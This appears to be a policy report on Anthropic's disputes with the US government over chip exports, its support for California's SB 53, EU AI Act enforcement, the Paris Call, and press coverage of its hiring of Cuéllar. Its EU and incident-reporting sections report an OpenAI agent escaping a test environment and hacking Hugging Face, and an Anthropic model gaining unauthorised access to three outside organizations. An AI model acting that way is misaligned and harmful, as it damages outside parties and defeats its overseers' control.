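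In September Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. ITI had asked Congress to remove three bills that Anthropic supported from the annual defense bill, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review sensitive chip sales to adversaries, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets. Anthropic's position was unpopular in its industry but not among Republicans generally. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action backed the bills, and the Senate had included them after the White House gave technical help.

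### The case for restricting sales

Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that China has talented researchers, money and electricity but not enough good chips. The strongest evidence for this comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. He also estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result.

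Anthropic's public summary attributes that whole range to the chip restrictions. The longer quotation in its formal comment does not support this, because Liang reached the figure of four only by adding a gap in how efficiently Chinese companies use data. Better chips would help make up for this gap, but the restrictions did not cause it.

Anthropic also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American developers had been increasing their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese developers only threefold. This is consistent with controls slowing China down, but the slowdown began almost a year before the first broad chip controls, so those controls cannot have started it. Earlier US restrictions on Huawei may have contributed.

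The evidence about Chinese chips is stronger. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came off the production line without defects. Based on the speeds in Anthropic's comment, the 910C scores about 12,480 on the US measure and the GB200 about 40,000. The H20 was therefore much weaker at arithmetic than the 910C, while the H200 is about a quarter stronger. On this measure, the H200 decision offered China a stronger chip than it could yet make, while the H20 decision offered it an advantage only in memory and software.

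Both sides can reasonably cite DeepSeek's success. Anthropic noted that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls, and argued that the company's progress showed how much Chinese developers depend on American hardware. Nvidia's supporters could answer that a company under an embargo still produced a leading model. DeepSeek's case alone cannot show what it would have built with more chips.

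A more basic objection is that leading in AI may not matter as much as Amodei thinks. He argued in an essay on 12 September 2026 that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Bauschard (2026) agreed in *The Race to What?* that democracies should not simply stop, but asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little.

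### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that cutting Chinese developers off from its chips gives Huawei a large captive market and the revenue to catch up. The argument is about software as much as hardware. Programmers write AI code for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another is slow and expensive, so Chinese developers have little reason to improve Huawei's tools as long as they use Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years.

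Administration officials adopted much of this reasoning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips at home. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau press release. Trump gave more domestic reasons, saying that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

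Anthropic's own evidence partly supports Nvidia's argument about dependence. DeepSeek reportedly thought Chinese chips and software would need years to become a workable alternative, and Anthropic conceded that America's software advantage was "less durable and harder to protect" than its advantage in chips. If both assessments are right, keeping developers on American software has some value.

But the plan works only if China accepts the chips, and Beijing had reasons to refuse. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks in the H20 soon after the administration allowed its sale, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), Bloomberg's report on the January rule, noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already described China as "rejecting"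 the H200. Some demand evidently remained, because three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster.

A ban would also probably do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic cited a forecast that China would spend $76 billion on its chip supply chain in 2025 and 2026, more than any other country. Beijing was already trying to replace American chips, and a few years of H200 imports seem unlikely to stop it. But those imports could take orders away from Huawei, which would lose revenue and practical experience.

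Much of the disagreement is about timing. Nvidia's argument concerns who will dominate the chip market over a decade or more. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the chips China receives now matter more than which software its programmers use later. Someone who expects slower progress has good reason to give Nvidia's argument more weight. Analytics India Magazine reported that Amodei, speaking at Davos, rejected the idea that chip sales spread American influence the way ordinary technology exports do.

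### Who stands to gain

Anthropic would benefit from the restrictions it supports, because it competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot for customers and needs large numbers of advanced chips itself. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article carried by People's Daily Online, attributed Amodei's September essay to competitive worries. Both outlets belong to the Chinese Communist Party, which has its own interest in the matter.

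Anthropic has also taken some commercial risk. eWeek's *Davos 2026* pointed out that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company two months before Amodei criticized Nvidia's sales at Davos. Leaving ITI put Anthropic at odds with a group that includes Google, one of its largest shareholders.

Nvidia's interest is larger and more direct. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for chips and commitments it could no longer use. The government now also has a financial interest, because it takes a quarter of the value of approved sales.

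### The November 2026 rule

The administration moved partway toward Anthropic's position in the autumn. A Chinese company does not need to import chips if it can rent them in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia. The bureau had already issued guidance on 31 May that sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the guidance did not settle what rules apply when another company owns the chips and a Chinese customer uses them over the internet.

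Since 19 November, a new rule has required sellers to get a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which 758 H200s would exceed. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold. Operators already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license.

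The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Anthropic had asked for action on smuggling through third countries since 2025. But the rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Anthropic had wanted to strengthen the Diffusion Rule. It had asked for restrictions on certain weights in March 2025, fifteen months before the government used other powers against Anthropic's own models.

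The bureau's stated aim was to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. That aim is close to Anthropic's reasoning and fits poorly with the H200 policy. None of the changes Morrison Foerster describes ends case-by-case review for buyers inside China, so a Chinese company could receive approved H200s in Hangzhou while its cloud provider would need a license to supply it with the same chips in Singapore.

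The rule may be weak evidence of what the officials who handle chip sales think. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia following reports about his private life and about a business associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. According to reports that Johnson cites, the associate had helped broker $12 billion in chip deals, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal is a more immediate explanation for the rule than Anthropic's lobbying. Trump said that bringing Huang back "isn't a bad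 idea", as Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*.

### Agreement on distillation

Anthropic and the administration agree much more about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy it. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic complains that Chinese companies break its terms of service to distill its models on a huge scale. Tarun Chhabra, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that Chinese developers use distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute" (Chhabra, 2025).

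The White House described such distillation campaigns as "adversarial" in an April 2026 memorandum, and by July the administration was threatening sanctions, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Axios reported the same day that Anthropic had left ITI. The company was in dispute with its own industry over chip sales to China while it supported the government's complaint about distillation.

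If Chhabra is right, distillation is partly a response to the chip shortage, which suggests that the controls are having an effect. But distillation also limits what the controls can achieve alone, since a company that can copy an expensive model's abilities needs less computing power of its own. One US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

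### Whether the disagreement cost Anthropic anything

No public record shows the government acting against Anthropic because of its views on chips. Officials explained the Pentagon's designation by citing the terms for using Claude and distrust of the company. According to an official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), the June ban resulted from Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5.

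The order of events also counts against a simple link between the chip disagreement and the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic publicly opposed H20 sales in March 2025, and the Pentagon still signed its agreement with the company that July. The General Services Administration announced its own deal in August, after Anthropic had criticized the decision to allow H20 sales again. The Pentagon began demanding "all lawful uses" that autumn, and Hegseth extended the demand to every AI contract on 9 January, eleven days before Amodei spoke at Davos.

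The dispute over chips may still have added to the ill will. Amodei had called a presidential decision crazy in front of an international audience, and Lutnick and Kessler, who defended the chip sales, also defended the ban on Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said in October 2026 that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His remark is good evidence that at least one senior official saw such controls as leverage, but it is not evidence that their use in June was connected to Anthropic's opinions about Nvidia.

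## The dispute over AI regulation in the United States and abroad

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The law, which Anthropic supported, was the first in the United States aimed at the most powerful AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

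### What SB 53 requires

The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

SB 53 deals with disasters, not everyday harms such as biased hiring software. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer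 or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law barely affects how the Pentagon uses Claude.

A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
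- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not let officials block a model or set a limit on how dangerous one may be. Each company decides what its framework contains, and the state can then enforce it.

Fines depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

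Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and imposed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The public cannot yet tell how well California enforces SB 53 or whether companies are reporting incidents. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

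### The working group and Anthropic's endorsement

After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on regulating advanced AI. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers check those disclosures, and that the government collect incident reports. It did not endorse a particular bill.

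The report also found that evidence had grown since the group's March draft that AI models could help novices with weapons, or that people could lose control of the models. A press release from the office of California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, quoted the passage. The law's preamble cites the working group.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September and described the group's approach as "trust but verify". The law relies more on trust than on verification, because it requires a company to say how it uses outside evaluators but does not require an independent audit.

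KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support California's AI safety bill. The company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying would require little extra work. It also wanted the bill to go further, including by requiring more detail about companies' tests and letting regulators update the rules.

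### Washington's push for preemption

The administration wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to include preemption in the annual defense bill.

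Anthropic's position stood out because most of the industry was courting the president. Two people told The Information that administration officials who worked on AI were already annoyed that Anthropic had hired several former Biden staffers. In June 2025, the company nearly hired a Republican as its top government relations official, then promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

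On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules but leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

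An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump's order. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December, eight days after the order, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. David Sacks replied on X with the best-known accusation against the company, that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

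Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks meant that an established company was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

A week later, Amodei responded in a public statement that Anthropic preferred a single national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He also argued that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming startups, because they are some of its most important customers.

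SB 53 is poor evidence for the charge. Few startups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and any that do face lighter duties until they pass the law's revenue threshold. Three advocacy groups, not Anthropic, sponsored the bill. The company endorsed it eight months after it was introduced, although it may have influenced the text in private before then.

A milder version of the charge, that Anthropic stood to gain from the law, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argued openly that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that already spends money on both benefits when its rivals have to do the same, though the rivals here are OpenAI, Google and Meta, not small firms. But a rule can be good for both the public and the company that asks for it, so showing that Anthropic stood to gain would not settle whether California was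 right to pass the law.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption, whatever Anthropic's motives, is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislature. Differences between state laws also add work without adding much safety. For example, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

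The federal government is also better placed to judge the worst dangers. It has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and the Commerce Department already tests advanced models. California's emergency office has neither advantage. California's lawmakers accepted a version of this reasoning when they barred the state's cities and counties, in SB 53, from making their own rules for frontier models.

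All of this supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but not removing them first, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, because that would have left developers with no binding rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic and the administration both said they wanted a national standard, but they disagreed about how strict it should be and whether states should have to wait for it.

SB 53 avoids part of the problem by letting California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule does not have to require companies to send their reports to California.

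### Where federal law stands

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had moved closer to combining preemption of state laws with obligations for AI companies. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

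In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that went further. It would require the most advanced developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. These details come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew them from a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed aides. The senators had not published a text.

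The power to block a model is close to what Amodei had asked for in June and goes well beyond Trump's executive order of the same month, which ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was still relying on voluntary promises. In September he gathered technology executives to sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

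News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that the Senate was unlikely to act on any AI issue before the November elections except AI's effect on electricity bills. SB 53 therefore still regulated what both sides had said Congress should regulate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models such as Claude since August 2025. A company outside Europe has to comply if it offers its model there. Every maker has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

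Article 55 places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

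A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and Anthropic has signed it. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

The European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules during their first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, including rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which may be why the date seemed uncertain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

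The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to fix a problem. It can also have a model taken off the European market, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

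#### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for makers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dozens of companies received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but a request is not an accusation.

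In October, press reports named Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of information requests from the EU AI Office. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

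No fine under these powers had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Act gives the EU much stronger powers than California has, but how the EU will use them against a large American company is still uncertain.

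### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anthropic signed it and the United States did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either.

Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. It omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

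The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves the companies much discretion. The text has no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power.

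Still, one passage is stronger than anything the Trump administration has accepted at home. It commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The commitment has little effect in countries that have no such standards.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he also asked them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

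The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation and medicine. He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

Guterres can only propose a framework, so his speech places no new duty on Anthropic. The United States had already rejected the general idea in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington opposed any attempt by international bodies to centralize control over AI.

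### One officer and several governments

Cuéllar helped design California's approach to AI regulation. That experience could help him with foreign regulators, including European officials, who may trust him because of it. It could also hurt him in Washington, because the Trump administration was trying to override California's approach.

The administration has also objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies. Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against it at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. An Anthropic signature that reassures Macron might look to the administration like support for rules the president opposes. A promise to put the US government first might worry Europeans, who lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an American order.

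Incident reporting is a good test of how serious this conflict is, because every government involved wants some form of it.

| Source of the duty | What Anthropic should report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | California's emergency office, in confidence |
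| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Paris Call | Serious cyber incidents and losses of control | None | Companies and governments that agree to share |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Significant jailbreaks, patterns of misuse and malicious activity | None published | The US government |

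The break-ins by Anthropic's model show how differently these duties can apply to the same event. Anthropic probably did not have to report them to California. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

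Europe has a better claim, because its code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But Anthropic could argue that the harm was not serious enough, or that the Act does not cover a model in internal testing. The promises to Washington are also hard to apply, because they seem to cover people misusing Claude rather than Claude acting on its own.

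The conflict between these reporting duties is mostly about extra work, because none forbids what another requires. Anthropic could satisfy all three governments by sending them the same report within the shortest deadline, even where the law did not require one. The US government has no obvious reason to object if the EU learns that a model broke into a company's network.

Which government hears first is a more sensitive issue, because Anthropic has promised Washington an early look at its threat reports. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". His complaint may have been unfair to OpenAI, since a headline on Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that the company notified the EU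 under the Act.

U.S. and EU rules could conflict after the report, when a regulator asks to examine the model. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but the June export ban applied to foreign inspectors too. If the ban had still been in force when the EU's powers took effect, Anthropic might have had to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, unless Commerce granted a license for the inspection. The ban ended 33 days before those powers began, but Lutnick can still reinstate it.

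## How news coverage explained the appointment

Most early articles about Cuéllar's appointment also described Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration. The coverage of 4 to 6 August 2026 contains good evidence that Anthropic hired Cuéllar during the conflicts and that his job includes relations with Washington. It contains only hints that Anthropic hired him because of the conflicts, and most of those hints trace back to one Reuters report.

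### The articles

The comparison covers nine versions of the story from those three days. Dastin wrote the Reuters report on 4 August, and the Colombian newspaper La República ran it in Spanish as *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026). The Next Web published its article the same day. The Indian magazine Business Today followed with *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* (2026), and the Chinese financial site 中财网 with *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026). PYMNTS, which covers payments and technology, ran *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*.

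The legal press covered the appointment because Cuéllar had been a judge. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, published *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026), and Legaltech News, a trade publication, published *Anthropic Hires Former CA Supreme Court Justice Tino Cuéllar* (2026). The ninth version is a post on At the Lectern, a law firm's blog about the California Supreme Court.

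The table shows the context each version's headline gave, the disputes the writer named, the source of the information and any reason offered for the hire. The entries for La República and Legaltech News cover only the headline and summary.

| Version | Setting in the headline | Disputes named | Where the information came from | Reason given for the hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin, for Reuters | "as Trump tensions persist" | Pentagon blacklist; export ban on models | Anthropic's spokesperson and statement; Oren Cass | None directly; Cuéllar is "tasked with finding common ground" |
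| Reuters, in La República | AI policy, without Trump | None in the summary | Reuters | His ability to build consensus and his experience |
| The Next Web | "as Trump tensions escalate" | Pentagon blacklist; export ban on models | Mostly Reuters | To manage government ties "amid" the disputes |
| Business Today | "as AI regulation debate intensifies" | Export ban on models | Reuters | His experience and ability to bring groups together |
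| 中财网 | Trump's "AI regulation challenge" | Pentagon blacklist; export ban on models | Almost certainly Reuters | To meet that challenge, according to the headline |
| PYMNTS | None | Order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement | None |
| Daily Journal | None | Pentagon designation; export ban on models | Anthropic's announcement; an email from a former colleague | None |
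| Legaltech News | None | None; "national and international scrutiny" | Not stated in the summary | None |
| At the Lectern | None | None | Anthropic's announcement | None |

Nine versions are too few to show how the press as a whole treated the appointment. The sample includes no television or radio reports and no article from a large national newspaper. Inferring a motive from a headline also takes some guesswork. For example, "to tackle AI policy" could describe Cuéllar's duties or Anthropic's reason for creating the post.

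### How many articles came from Reuters

Dastin's report included several details that are not in Anthropic's announcement. A company spokesperson told him who Cuéllar would report to, where Cuéllar would work, and what qualities the company wanted. Dastin also interviewed Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass. These details make it fairly easy to tell who relied on his report.

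The Next Web credited Reuters for the comments from both the spokesperson and Cass, and Business Today cited "a Reuters report". 中财网 named no source, but its writer mentioned that Cuéllar would report to Amodei and gave the facts in nearly the same order as Dastin. 中财网 also posted the article just after 10 a.m. San Francisco time on the day of the announcement, which left little time for original reporting.

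The Italian magazine Internazionale and the stock exchange operator Euronext also reprinted Dastin's Reuters article, Euronext word for word. The American radio station 93.3 The Drive published it under the original headline. These three reprints bring the sample to twelve items, eight of which are based on Dastin's reporting. The statement that Cuéllar's task was to find common ground with Trump appeared on several sites, but always in the same sentence, so the repetition is not independent confirmation.

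Business Today also changed the wording it copied from Dastin. Dastin attributed the description of Cuéllar as a consensus builder to Anthropic's spokesperson. Business Today wrote that Cuéllar "reportedly" had experience that made him seem like a consensus builder, so its readers could not tell that the praise came from his new employer. Dastin also wrote, without naming a source, that Cuéllar "is tasked with" finding common ground. Business Today wrote instead that Anthropic "expects him to work with" the Trump administration.

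中财网 changed Dastin's headline the most. Its version translates roughly as "Anthropic appoints former White House official to meet Trump's AI regulation challenge". Dastin's headline used the word "as" to mention the tensions as background, while the Chinese one presented responding to Trump's policies as the purpose of the appointment. The article contains no additional evidence for this.

PYMNTS, the Daily Journal and At the Lectern did not rely on Reuters, so their coverage provides a rough check on its account. None of them described Cuéllar's job as repairing relations with Trump. The Daily Journal came closest, writing that he would lead government relations "as the company faces high-profile disputes" with the administration.

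### Anthropic's version

Anthropic did not name Trump or the Pentagon in its announcement. It wrote that Cuéllar was arriving "at a pivotal moment for Anthropic's work with governments around the world" and listed the subjects that leaders were debating, such as AI's effects on economies and security. Daniela Amodei described partners that included "civil society, and community groups" as well as governments. Only Cuéllar referred directly to US policymaking, mentioning policymakers "in the US and around the world" in his statement.

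Anthropic also left out the party politics of his career. It said he had worked in three presidential administrations but did not name the presidents, who were all Democrats. It did mention that the task force on nuclear proliferation he co-chaired was bipartisan. Dastin named Obama and noted that Trump's administration is Republican, which made the appointment look more like an attempt to cross a political divide.

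Dastin's phrase about common ground may have come from Anthropic, which wrote that Cuéllar would be "finding common cause with heads of state and policy leaders". Dastin may have applied this general phrase to the government with which Anthropic had the most obvious disagreements, or the spokesperson may have told him directly that Trump's administration was a priority. His sentence has no attribution, so readers cannot tell whether it reports an instruction to Cuéllar or Dastin's interpretation of the job.

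Anthropic's announcement did not mention the disputes, but this is weak evidence that they were unimportant, because Anthropic would probably have left them out even if they had prompted the hire. Companies seldom mention lawsuits when they welcome a new executive, and Anthropic was still asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn the Pentagon's designation.

### Tensions that "persist" or "escalate"

Reuters and The Next Web disagreed about whether tensions were growing. Reuters used the word "persist" in its headline, while The Next Web used "escalate".

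"Persist" fits the facts better. The Pentagon's designation was still in force and neither court had ruled on the main questions. But Lutnick had lifted the export ban five weeks earlier, as The Next Web's article acknowledged. In June, the same site had reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026) that Trump thought the company had "behaved very responsibly". The August article describes no new action against Anthropic after that.

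PYMNTS reported that on the day of the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI planned to meet White House officials about voluntary federal cybersecurity assessments of advanced models. The other versions left out this sign of cooperation. The word "escalate" could describe the first half of the year, but it was out of date by August.

The Daily Journal wrote that Anthropic "faces two disputes" with the administration and described the June order, but did not mention that Lutnick had withdrawn it. It also wrote that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk "throughout the federal government", although the ban at other agencies came from a separate order by Trump. PYMNTS mentioned Trump's order but not that Judge Lin had blocked it in March.

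### What the coverage left out

None of the seven full articles or two summaries mentions AI chips. The Next Web's phrase "export fights" refers to the disputes over exports of Anthropic's own models.

The coverage omitted the chip dispute, most likely because it had not led to a lawsuit or an order against Anthropic. The Pentagon dispute and the model ban had both led to government actions on specific dates, which a reporter could summarize in a sentence. Chip policy will still be part of Cuéllar's job, since he oversees all of the company's policy work.

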